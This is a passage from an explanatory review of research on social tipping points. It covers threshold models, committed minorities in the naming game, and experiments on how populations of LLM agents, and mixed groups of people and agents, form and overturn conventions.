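These examples are deliberately sensitive to small changes. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, more than half will stall at zero or one rioter because the instigator or the next person is missing. In his simulations, a crowd that would otherwise have rioted in full also usually stopped at one rioter when people gave extra weight to friends. Real people follow their thresholds less strictly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found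 that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to who is in the crowd, because somebody will occasionally act before reaching their threshold and fill a gap in the sequence. A single AI agent therefore matters less in a realistic population than in Granovetter's example, and the whole distribution of thresholds matters more.

### A laboratory test with drifting preferences

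Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, derived them from payoffs and tested the result on 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, a computer paired participants at random, and each participant chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Individuals' preferences then changed to green at random times, until everyone would have earned more if the whole group had switched to green.

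A penalty for choosing a different colour from one's partner discouraged people from leaving blue. The penalty grew with the number of people in the group who chose the other colour, so whoever left blue first lost the most. Participants knew how preferences were shifting, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why a group stayed with blue.

In the model, a person's threshold is

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

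where b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which the person expects their own switch to bring the change forward. The group's tipping threshold is the value of f for someone with γ = 0, who expects to make no difference. Once that share has switched, even such people gain by following. If the benefit is 14% of the penalty, the tipping threshold is 43%. If it is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30%.

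This difference has a large effect on how many people are willing to go first, which requires a personal threshold of zero or below. Using the formula and Andreoni and colleagues' estimates of how γ varies, about 1% of people who prefer green would start alone when the tipping threshold is 43%, while 55% would do so when the tipping threshold is 30%. The model therefore predicts that almost all groups with a tipping threshold below 35% will change and that very few above it will.

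| What the researchers varied | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
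| Faster feedback on behaviour | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the first four conditions, the model correctly predicted whether a group would tip in 23 of 24 cases, or 96%. Twelve of the groups tipped, and the one wrong prediction was for a group with a threshold of 23% that stayed with blue. Andreoni and colleagues estimated γ partly from these groups, but the model also did well when they estimated γ from half of the conditions and predicted the others.

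The last five conditions are a weaker test of the model. They kept the payoffs at the baseline level, where no group had changed, and altered people's expectations or added a reward. Sixteen of the 30 groups then changed. The model can fit this result with higher values of γ, but the researchers inferred those values from the groups' behavior. To predict a real change of norm, one would have to measure both expectations and payoffs beforehand.

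### Why participants kept a norm that hurt them

When participants could set the penalty themselves, they chose penalties that put the tipping threshold at 40% on average, and five of six groups stayed with the blue norm. They could have made switching easier for everyone by choosing a lower penalty. By the formula, a 40% threshold corresponds to a penalty five times the benefit, and cutting that penalty by a third would have lowered the threshold to 35%.

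Participants even raised the penalties over time. Andreoni and colleagues' analysis suggests that participants did this to avoid the losses of a transition, when some people have changed colour and others have not. People who had just lost a lot from a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty, which punished others for a loss they may not have caused. Each increase protected people from mismatches in the short run but made the better norm harder to reach.

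The most successful remedy was to poll people on which colour they wanted, at a point when a clear majority was likely to prefer green. Publishing the typical preferences of earlier groups also helped. Both gave people a reason to expect that others would follow. Faster feedback about what others were choosing did not, since it mostly showed that blue still dominated. People with this feedback made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline. The difference could matter for a chatbot that people consult about norms, because telling them what most people privately prefer would resemble the poll, while telling them what most people currently do would resemble the faster feedback.

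Rewarding the early switchers produced a group of instigators every time, but only half of the groups tipped. Instigators tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conformity than other participants, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. The reward did not sway people who were slightly less willing to switch, and a change needs those people to spread. AI agents with very low thresholds have the same limitation. If they make up 20% of a population and the most willing person has a threshold of 25%, no people will switch.

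The penalties were amounts of money and the participants were students who would not meet again in the same roles, so the 35% figure shouldn't be applied to norms outside the laboratory. The formula is more widely useful because it shows which quantities to measure, though "benefit" and "penalty" are much harder to quantify when the penalty is a bereaved friend's opinion.

### The amplifier effect

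Whether AI agents would speed up a change depends on whether their thresholds are lower or higher than people's. Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, compared the two by giving LLMs a choice experiment that people had already taken, with one setting about supporting a policy and another about adopting an app.

In a choice experiment, participants choose between options that differ in several features, which here included how many others had already adopted. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. The threshold is the smallest share of adopters that makes adopting more attractive than not adopting. In a simplified example, if the policy's other features leave it 2 points short of being acceptable to an agent and support from everybody would add 5 points, the agent's threshold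 is 2/5, or 40%. If support from everybody would add 10 points, the threshold is 20%.

In the policy study, this social signal accounted for about 13% of the total feature weight for people and about 51% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Hitz and colleagues then simulated how policy support and app adoption spread on 18 networks, starting with a random 1% of the population as adopters. When GPT agents made up 20% of the population, policy support ended at 1.14 times the level in an all-human population, and app adoption at 2.22 times. They call this increase the amplifier effect.

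The mechanism is the one in Granovetter's crowd, where agents with low thresholds fill gaps that would stop a human cascade. The ratios don't measure how many people are involved. An increase to 2.22 times the human level could mean a rise from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 89%. The ratios also differ so much between the two behaviours that neither is a good estimate for a third behaviour.

The study has several limits as evidence about AI agents in actual use. The original models were GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both far behind current ones. The researchers gave them the personal characteristics of survey respondents, so they were stand-ins for people as much as agents in their own right. A shopping assistant would have instructions from its developer and its user. The people in the comparison made hypothetical choices, without a real app to learn or real friends who might object.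 The simulations also held each threshold fixed, but people may become more or less willing to adopt a behaviour as they learn about it, and may react differently once they know some adopters are machines.

Sensitivity to others can raise an adoption threshold as well as lower it. In Andreoni and colleagues' formula, a larger penalty for standing out raises the threshold because most people still follow the old norm. In the choice experiment, GPT-3.5's sensitivity went together with early adoption. Both results can hold, because an agent may treat a few adopters as a recommendation and switch early, or treat the many non-adopters as a warning and switch late. Supporting a policy or installing an app rarely offends people who have not done so, but sending an AI-written condolence note might. An amplifier effect for apps therefore does not establish one for contested social norms.

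### Thresholds of newer models

Hitz and colleagues extended the comparison to five models in a revision from November 2026, adding GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini was the exception to the general pattern, because the social signal had a weight of 11.8% in its policy choices, slightly less than for people. An amplifier effect therefore depends on the model, and a company could remove or create one by updating its product.

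The most recent models still respond strongly to others' reported answers in some tasks. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill in the missing word in a sentence. They put each question to a model 100 times to measure how often it gave each answer. They then told the model that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often, and asked it to choose between words. If the model had already produced that word unprompted at least 5% of the time, one reported participant raised the word's share of answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49, with most of the increase coming from the first five. With ten participants, the average shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8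 Flash.

When the other participants chose a word with a very different meaning, the models hardly changed their choices. This suggests that AI agents would follow others most readily on pure conventions, where all the alternatives are acceptable, and least readily where the new behaviour conflicts with what the model would otherwise recommend. The experiment doesn't yield a threshold, though, because the reported participants always agreed with one another, and an agent that follows five out of five may not follow five out of fifty.

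Other conformity tests found large differences between models. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models conformed more when names were attached than in an anonymous setting, but GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B did not. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews experiments in which models conformed more when a task was difficult or they were uncertain. Models may well be uncertain about a norm that is still forming.

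Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured something closer to Granovetter's threshold. They told an LLM agent how many of the accounts it followed had supported a political post and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of supporters and accounts followed. The agent almost never shared the post when 2 of 10 accounts had supported it. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The proportion of supporters needed for a 50% chance of sharing fell from about 30% when the agent followed 20 accounts to about 10% when it followed 152.

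The agent's threshold was therefore neither a fixed share nor a fixed number of its contacts. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) also found that the majority's influence varied with group size and between models. The post's content mattered most when the agent had few contacts. When one of its three contacts supported a post, the agent shared the one about the right to own a gun 82% of the time and each of the other three at most 23% of the time.

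Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 such agents. Predictions from the full set of measurements closely matched the simulations. Predictions from a single average curve that ignored the number of contacts usually overestimated how easily posts spread, and on networks with a few very well-connected agents they were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. The amplifier simulations, which gave each agent one fixed threshold, could contain similar errors.

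Each agent was also asked again whenever another contact shared the post. If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing each time it is asked, it has a 41% chance of having shared after being asked five times. A population of agents that check often can therefore adopt a behaviour that each agent would probably decline on any given occasion. The measurements all come from one small model, Mistral 7B, instructed to maximise engagement, so the 10% and 30% figures shouldn't be used for other agents.

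Instructions can greatly change a threshold. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked small models whether they would accept a forecast of the next day's temperature, given how many of ten peers had accepted it. The models accepted a plausible forecast after three peers had if the peers were experts, but needed more than nine if the peers were unreliable. Agents with a credulous persona accepted even implausible forecasts after one peer had, while those with a sceptical persona never accepted any. The prompt described the remaining peers as having "not weighed in". Followers of an established norm have already made a choice, and some may object to a different one, so these thresholds are probably too low for a norm that has to displace another.

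### Whether low thresholds speed a return

AI agents that help a new norm take over quickly might also bring back the old one just as quickly once opinion changes. Neither Granovetter's basic model nor the amplifier simulations can show this, because in both nobody gives up a behaviour after adopting it. Granovetter did note that people who leave can set off a "reverse bandwagon".

When people can switch in both directions, a low threshold for adopting a new norm often means a high threshold for leaving it. In Andreoni and colleagues' formula, with a benefit of 40% of the penalty, someone who prefers green but expects to have no influence leaves blue once 30% of the group has switched. If everyone has moved to green and this person still prefers it, they go back only when more than 70% have returned to blue. They would go back at 30% only if they had also come to prefer blue. AI agents that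 adopt a norm early because it suits their instructions would therefore be among the last to give it up, unless someone changes the instructions.

AI agents could even revive a practice that people have abandoned. In the crowd where AI agents with a threshold of 1 replaced every fifth person, suppose a scandal stops all 80 people from sending AI-written notes. The 20 agents keep sending them, since each still has others to follow. When the scandal is forgotten and people's old thresholds apply again, those 20 agents bring back 17 people in the first round and eventually everybody.

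Low thresholds speed up a return to the old norm only if agents respond to its revival as readily as they did to the new norm's arrival. An LLM might respond this way if its prompt reported that a fifth of its contacts had gone back to writing their own notes, and it treated this as the latest development. The conformity results make this plausible when the model would accept either option. Such agents would speed up change in both directions, and a population with many of them could swing back and forth between the norms.

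Banerjee and Moghaddas tested how easily agents give up their belief in a forecast. They placed 30 agents on a network, gradually raised the share of permanent believers until the whole group accepted the forecast, and then reduced that share to zero. Every agent still accepted the forecast. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible forecasts. These were hard to establish, but agents who accepted them held them almost as firmly as more plausible ones.

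This is lock-in, and it occurred in agents that a few peers could persuade to adopt a plausible belief. How readily an AI agent adopts a norm is therefore a poor guide to how readily the agent will abandon it. However, the models were small, and the simulation tested only whether agents kept a belief after its permanent supporters had gone. No agent argued for a different forecast, whereas people who want an old norm back usually follow it themselves and criticise those who don't.

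## Committed minorities and tipping points

In the crowds of the previous section, a change could stall because nobody was willing to go first. But some individuals, such as a campaigner, a firm with a house style or a frozen AI model, keep using the same variant whatever everyone else does. They form a committed minority, and the smallest one that can overturn an established convention is the critical mass, or tipping point. It is about 10% of the population in the standard model and about 25% in an experiment with people, while in populations of LLMs it has ranged from 2% to 67%. Much of this variation comes from the rule everyone else uses to decide what to say, so no single percentage applies to conventions in general.

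### The naming game

Research on critical mass often uses the naming game, a model of how a population comes to share a word without anybody in charge. It goes back to work by Luc Steels in the 1990s. Each individual keeps a list of words for the same thing, and all the lists start empty. The standard version, as De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues set out in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), repeats four steps:

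1. Pick a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says a random word from their list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener's list contains the word, both of them delete every other word.
4. If it doesn't, the listener adds the word to their list.

Suppose the words are openings for a condolence note. Ann knows both "My condolences" and "I'm so sorry", and Ben knows only "I'm so sorry". If Ann says "I'm so sorry", they agree, and both keep only that opening. If she says "My condolences", Ben adds it to his list.

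At first people collect many different words. Then their lists begin to overlap, more exchanges succeed, and one word quickly displaces the rest. The number of exchanges needed grows with the population size to the power 1.5, so a population four times as large needs eight times as many exchanges, or twice as many per person. Nobody in the game aims for general agreement or knows how common a word is.

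### Two words and a committed minority

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, limited the game to two words and added people who never change theirs. Everyone begins with word B except a committed share p, who always say A. The other people fall into three groups: a share x with only A on their lists, a share y with only B, and a share u with both. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, these shares change at the rates

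dx/dt = −xy + u² + ux + 1.5pu

dy/dt = −xy + u² + uy − py

One unit of time contains as many exchanges as there are people. The term xy covers meetings between someone with only A and someone with only B. The listener learns the other word and joins the group with both, so x and y shrink at the same rate. When two people with both words meet, they agree on the word the speaker says, which adds u² to the growth rates of both x and y. The terms ux and uy cover meetings between someone with both words and someone with only one, after which the person with both tends to keep only the word they share.

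The committed people account for the remaining terms. Each listener who has only B meets a committed speaker with probability p and learns A, which gives the loss py. People with both words drop B when they hear A from a committed speaker or, half as often, when they say A to a committed listener, which gives the factor of 1.5.

When the committed minority is small, the old convention survives because people who learn A soon meet a B user and drop A. At p = 5%, about 5.5% of the population have both words at any time, and 89% still have only B. A larger minority creates more people with both words, which leaves fewer people who have only B and can make them drop A. At p = 9%, the share with both words is 12%.

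| Committed minority | Only B, while the old convention holds | Only B, at the unstable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
| 9.8% | 65% | 65% |
| Above 9.8% | No such state | No such state |

Like the 40% line in the coordination game, the unstable equilibrium is a dividing line, and a disturbance that pushes the population past it ends the old convention. As the minority grows, the stable state and this dividing line move closer together. At p = 9.79% they meet and vanish, leaving only the equilibrium in which everybody says A, so the change is sudden. Just below the critical mass, about 65% of people still use only B, and just above it the share falls to zero.

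In a finite population, chance meetings will eventually overturn the old convention even when the minority is below the critical mass. Xie and colleagues found that above the critical mass, the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population size, so a million people need about twice as long as a thousand. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large society would effectively never change. If a population of 100 took 1,000 rounds, one of 200 would take roughly a million.

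Movement can remove even this barrier. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes a model in which committed agents change places with their neighbours on a network, and everyone else follows the recent majority around them. In many configurations the new convention always won eventually, and more mobile committed agents sped this up the most.

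The figure of 10% depends on details that are hard to observe in real life. If only the listener updates their list after an exchange, the critical mass falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). Baronchelli's review, *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), gives a range of 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) shows that a population already holding many different opinions is easier to win over than a united one. The existence of a tipping point is less sensitive to the model's details than its location is. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two further behavioural parameters to the model and still found a critical mass.

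### An experiment with ten groups of people

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the computer paired members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was.

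Once nearly everyone was using the same name, a committed minority began entering a different one, such as "Mary", and kept doing so until the end. The minority made up a fixed share of each group, between 15% and 35%. Centola and colleagues describe its members only as "confederates" with a predetermined answer, so it's unclear whether they were people or programs. Participants couldn't tell them apart from anyone else, and in the model, a committed agent is any agent that always gives the same answer.

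In the five groups where the minority was 21% or smaller, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where the minority was 25% or larger, between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted the new name when the minority was 25% to 27%, and all of them did when it was 31%, the largest size. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the minority that failed.

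No group had a minority between 21% and 25%, so the experiment can only place the critical mass somewhere in that range. Ten groups are also too few to show how often a minority near the boundary would succeed. In simulations of groups this small and sessions this short, a minority of anywhere from 20% to 30% could succeed or fail.

### Why memory matters

Centola and colleagues explained the higher threshold with a different rule for how individuals choose a name. In the naming game, someone with two names on their list picks one at random. In Centola and colleagues' model, people choose the name they heard most often in their last M interactions as a listener. In a population that has long used one name, a new name must therefore outnumber the old one in a person's memory before that person will say it.

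The effect of memory length, M, is easiest to see at the start of a campaign, when only the committed members use the new name. If they make up 20% of the group, someone who remembers three interactions has about a 10% chance of having heard the new name in most of them. For someone who remembers twelve, the chance is 0.4%. People who have mostly heard the new name adopt it and repeat it to others. When memories are long, there are almost no such early converts, so it takes a larger committed minority to produce them.

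In simulations, the critical mass is above 10% at M = 4 and about 40% at M = 100. Centola and colleagues used data from earlier naming experiments to estimate M at 12, for which the model predicts a critical mass of 24.2% in large populations. The model's decision rule also correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices in the new experiment. Since most choices in a settled group are easy to predict, the match between the predicted and observed tipping points is better evidence for the model.

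The experiment tests the mechanism well but, as Centola and colleagues stress, is a weak guide to the size of the critical mass elsewhere. The participants had no attachment to the established name and had known it for about an hour at most. In the model, the critical mass rises if people prefer the established convention, although a minority could still succeed when people valued that convention twice as much as the alternative. Observational studies of women in leadership suggest a critical mass of 30% to 40%, and some linguistic changes seem to have started with as little as 0.3% of the population. In these cases, M is unknown and nobody has measured the minority's commitment.

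### Conventions in populations of LLMs

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the people with LLMs. In most runs, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs, each choosing a letter from a list of ten. The prompt described a two-player game in which a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50, and it listed the agent's last five interactions. It didn't mention a wider population or offer a reward for general agreement.

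With each of the four models tested, the agents settled on a single letter. Those using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds, while those using the older Llama 2 took longer. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and with lists of 26 letters. A shared convention can form among LLMs without central direction, as it does among people, though here the experimenters gave the agents their reason to coordinate.

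Some letters won more often than others, partly because individual agents already preferred them. When the whole alphabet was available, for instance, agents strongly favoured "A" from the start, and so did the population. But some populations favoured a letter even though individual agents had no measurable preference for it.

A case with two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. After one interaction the choices were still balanced, because the agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. The imbalance appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, so that it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45%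 of the time.

The agent thus responded differently to two histories that were mirror images of each other. Across the most likely histories, M's share of third choices rose to 56%. Agents then met M more often in successful exchanges and repeated it, so its lead grew until every agent used it. Testing a single agent before it has any history would not reveal this bias.

### Critical masses from 2% to 67%

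Ashery and colleagues next added committed agents to populations that had already agreed on one of two letters. The critical mass needed to overturn that agreement depended on the model and the letter. A letter that tended to win from a fresh start was harder to displace than one that tended to lose. For one letter in a Llama 3 population, one committed agent out of 48 (2%) was enough, while a Llama 2 population required as much as 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

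The extremes are not perfectly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five and their population was twice as large. Even so, the results differ from the standard model, where Xie and colleagues' 9.8% applies equally to A and B because the rule treats the words alike. An LLM's response to its history can favour one word, and the population's critical mass then depends on which convention is replacing which.

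These models are also well behind current ones, so the particular percentages have probably gone out of date.

### Whether the models recall the experiment

LLMs are trained on text that includes papers on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, 2025) argue that the agents may have recognised the set-up and reproduced what the literature reports. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted convergence.

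They also object that the experiment's code makes agents keep only the last matching word, as in step 3 of the naming game, so further matches are unsurprising.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defend that rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that it concerns pairs, whereas the question is how pairs that first agree on different words all come to share one. An experiment by De Nobili and colleagues partly supports them. It kept the deletion rule but let an LLM decide whether to accept each word, and 150 agents running Microsoft's Phi-3 at its least random setting had not agreed after 175,000 exchanges. However, the prompt asked whether to "add" the word to the list, so a model could sensibly refuse a word that was already on it.

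To check whether recall could explain the results, Ashery and colleagues repeated the questioning and asked whether the opponent was one player or a population. Every model answered that it was one player. If agents with that belief always repeated their first successful word, the population would stay divided, because different pairs start with different words. Recall also would not explain why committed agents can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandon one on their own, since models that knew only that such games end in agreement should have kept the agreement they had.

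The reply is convincing about the outcome of the game, because an LLM could not have learned from any paper that M should beat Q, and the favoured word differs between models. It is less convincing about the rules that individual agents follow. A model may well have learned from the literature to repeat what works and to follow its partner after a failure, and agents that do this could both form conventions and give way to a persistent minority. Asking a model what it recognises doesn't settle this, because it may recognise a game without using that knowledge to play.

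How much this matters depends on the purpose. Predicting what a population of AI agents will do requires knowing their rule, wherever it came from. The problem is more serious for someone who wants to use LLMs as stand-ins for people, because a model trained on accounts of human experiments could match their results for the wrong reason. Ashery and colleagues say they study LLMs as agents in their own right. Barrie and Törnberg point out that a similar problem arises with human participants, because economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others.

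### Turning an LLM into a table

Running an LLM for every exchange is too slow and expensive for large populations. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, avoids this. With two words to choose from, an interaction has four possible outcomes, depending on which word the agent said and which it heard. An agent that remembers up to five interactions therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories.

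Flint and colleagues prompted the LLM with each of these memories and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. The resulting table fully describes the agent's behaviour in this game. A simulated agent looks up its current memory, picks a word according to the listed probabilities, and adds the exchange to its memory. Simulations using the table closely matched ones that ran the LLM itself. The table-based simulations also have no rule that deletes words, so the objection about the code doesn't apply to them.

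For very large populations, the table gives an equation in the style of Xie and colleagues:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. The share falls as new exchanges replace the memories of agents who have memory k, and rises as other agents acquire memory k through their meetings.

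### Why large populations become predictable

Flint and colleagues ran this model with tables from four LLMs and eleven pairs of words, many of them from a collection used to test for stereotypes. In small populations, either word could win, because a few chance matches at the start could decide the outcome. As the population grew, the same word won more often, and above a certain size it won every time. For GPT-4o and one of the pairs, the favoured word won 63%, 72%, 98% and then 100% of runs at increasing population sizes.

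Most of this happens because chance events average out as their number grows. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time gives a majority of heads in only about 58% of runs of 25 tosses, but in more than 99.9% of runs of 10,000. Likewise, chance can outweigh a slight lean in the table when the group is small, but the lean decides the result when the group is large. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for one pair of words in Llama 3.1, to about 10,000, for another pair in Alibaba's QwQ.

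Predicting the outcome requires the whole table, and the first choices of isolated agents are a poor guide. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet in large populations two models settled on "her" and two on "his". In one Llama case, individual agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended towards the other. With two other word pairs, large Llama populations never reached agreement. Testing a single agent, or even a small group, could therefore fail to show what thousands of agents would do.

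All agents in a simulation used the same table. This assumption fits a company that deploys many copies of one model with the same instructions. But a mixture of models, or of people with different habits, would have many tables, and the biases might partly cancel.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the critical mass varied with group size in small populations but settled to a fixed value in large ones. That value depended on which convention was established and which one challenged it. In a population running a DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. A third option sometimes made an established convention easier to displace, so a convention that withstands one challenger may still be vulnerable when other alternatives are available.

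### Where the committed agents sit

In the models described so far, any agent could interact with any other. In October 2026, Passaro, Flint and colleagues published *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, in which agents with the earlier tables are connected in networks. For the tipping experiments, they used 10,000 agents who could interact only with their direct contacts. In one network, half of the agents had four or five contacts, while the best-connected 2.5%, the hubs, had 55 on average. In another, the number of contacts varied much less from agent to agent.

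The critical mass was lowest when the committed agents were hubs and highest when they were the agents with the fewest contacts. This order held in every condition, though with some ties. On the unequal network, the median critical mass was 3% for hubs, 16% for agents chosen at random and 35% for those with the fewest contacts.

A calculation made for this reference accounts for nearly all of the difference. If each exchange uses a randomly chosen link, as in the study's main set-up, an agent with ten times as many contacts takes part in ten times as many exchanges. The table shows each median critical mass as the share of all conversational turns that the committed agents take.

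| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass, unequal network | Their share of turns | Critical mass, more even network | Their share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Random | 16% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Fewest contacts | 35% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

Measured this way, the critical mass is almost the same wherever the committed agents sit. Hubs seem to be powerful only because others hear from them more often. This compares medians, so individual models and word pairs may differ. Still, it suggests that share of turns is a more useful measure for real populations than a head count. For example, a single chatbot that takes part in a third of all two-way conversations about condolence notes takes a sixth of the turns, so it would count as a sixth of the population.

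Results also varied very widely around the medians. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the established convention collapsed without any committed agents, and Passaro and colleagues left these out of their comparison of models. In 27 others, committed agents overturned the convention only when they made up at least 95% of the population.

Limiting agents to a few contacts had less consistent effects. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions were easier to overturn on sparse networks than in a population where anyone could meet anyone. In Phi-4 populations, the median critical mass needed to overturn the stronger word fell from 29% with unrestricted mixing to 13% when every agent had four contacts. With Llama, the stronger word became harder to overturn, and the critical mass rose from 24% to 31%. Sparse networks also made agreement up to twelve times slower, since neighbours can settle on a local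 word that conflicts with everyone else's. With some models, tests on freely mixing populations can therefore overstate how robust a convention is.

### Whether these conventions are norms

Under the definitions used here, the naming game produces a convention rather than a norm. Agents match their partners because a mismatch loses points, and no agent approves or disapproves of anything. Shymanski and colleagues, like Ye and Zino, still use "convention" and "norm" interchangeably, since their model only describes how a behaviour spreads.

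Anagnou and Salge (2026, *In Search of Machine Normativity*) object to definitions of norms that require human psychology, such as beliefs about what others expect, because AI systems might maintain norms by other means. They propose three behavioural tests. First, the population must come to act alike. Second, its members must maintain the pattern by rewarding or penalising one another, so that removing their ability to do so would end the pattern, or would have stopped it from forming. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to produce different patterns, just as countries differ in which side of the road they drive on.

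Anagnou and Salge judge that the letters in Ashery and colleagues' experiment pass their test, because agents raise or lower each other's scores by matching or not, and different runs produce different letters. The collective bias makes this a weak pass. Flint and colleagues' large populations fail because the agents settle on the same word every time. Anagnou and Salge call this pattern "social scaffolding", in which agents influence one another but the structure of their interaction fixes the result in advance.

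This has the odd consequence that the same word, used by the same kind of agent for the same reason, can be a norm in a group of 100 but not in a group of 10,000. One could instead require only that the alternative would hold if the population ever adopted it. Flint and colleagues' equations show that it sometimes would, since both words can be stable even when a population starting fresh can reach only one of them. Anagnou and Salge explicitly reject this weaker condition, but it is the relevant one for studying how a committed minority might change a convention, because the minority has to move the population to a state it would not have reached by itself.

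Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the experimenters told the agents to maximise points and decided that matching would earn them. The results therefore show that LLMs can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own. An AI agent that buys supplies for a firm might be told only to get a good deal and be helpful, with no score for either. Whether many such agents would start to penalise one another for, say, hard bargaining depends on what their training has made them respond to. Anagnou and Salge suggest giving agents open-ended instructions of this kind, letting them react to each other's conduct, and checking whether sanctions change what they do or only what they say.

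## Shared conventions in groups of people and AI agents

The minorities that tried to overturn a convention in the previous section never changed their own behaviour, but in a workplace chat or an online forum, both AI agents and people adjust to others. The most direct experiment on such mixed groups found that a few agents helped people agree, while larger numbers made agreement harder. When agents formed a large majority, groups agreed again, but on the convention the agents favoured. The experiment tested only one group at each share of agents, so this pattern is closer to a hypothesis than an established result.

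### Describing a shape together

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and LLM agents into groups of 24 and showed every member the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the members at random. Both partners described the figure in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many or which ones.

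Agreement is the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of members' sentences in the last round, with identical sentences scoring 1.

| AI agents | People | Agreement | Compared with the all-human group | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | People |
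| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | People |

Chen and colleagues describe three regimes, which depend on the proportion of agents in the group. When there are few agents, the group settles on a human convention, and the agents help establish it. When agents make up a third or half of the group, neither people nor agents fully adopt the other's convention. When agents make up three quarters, people adopt the agents' convention.

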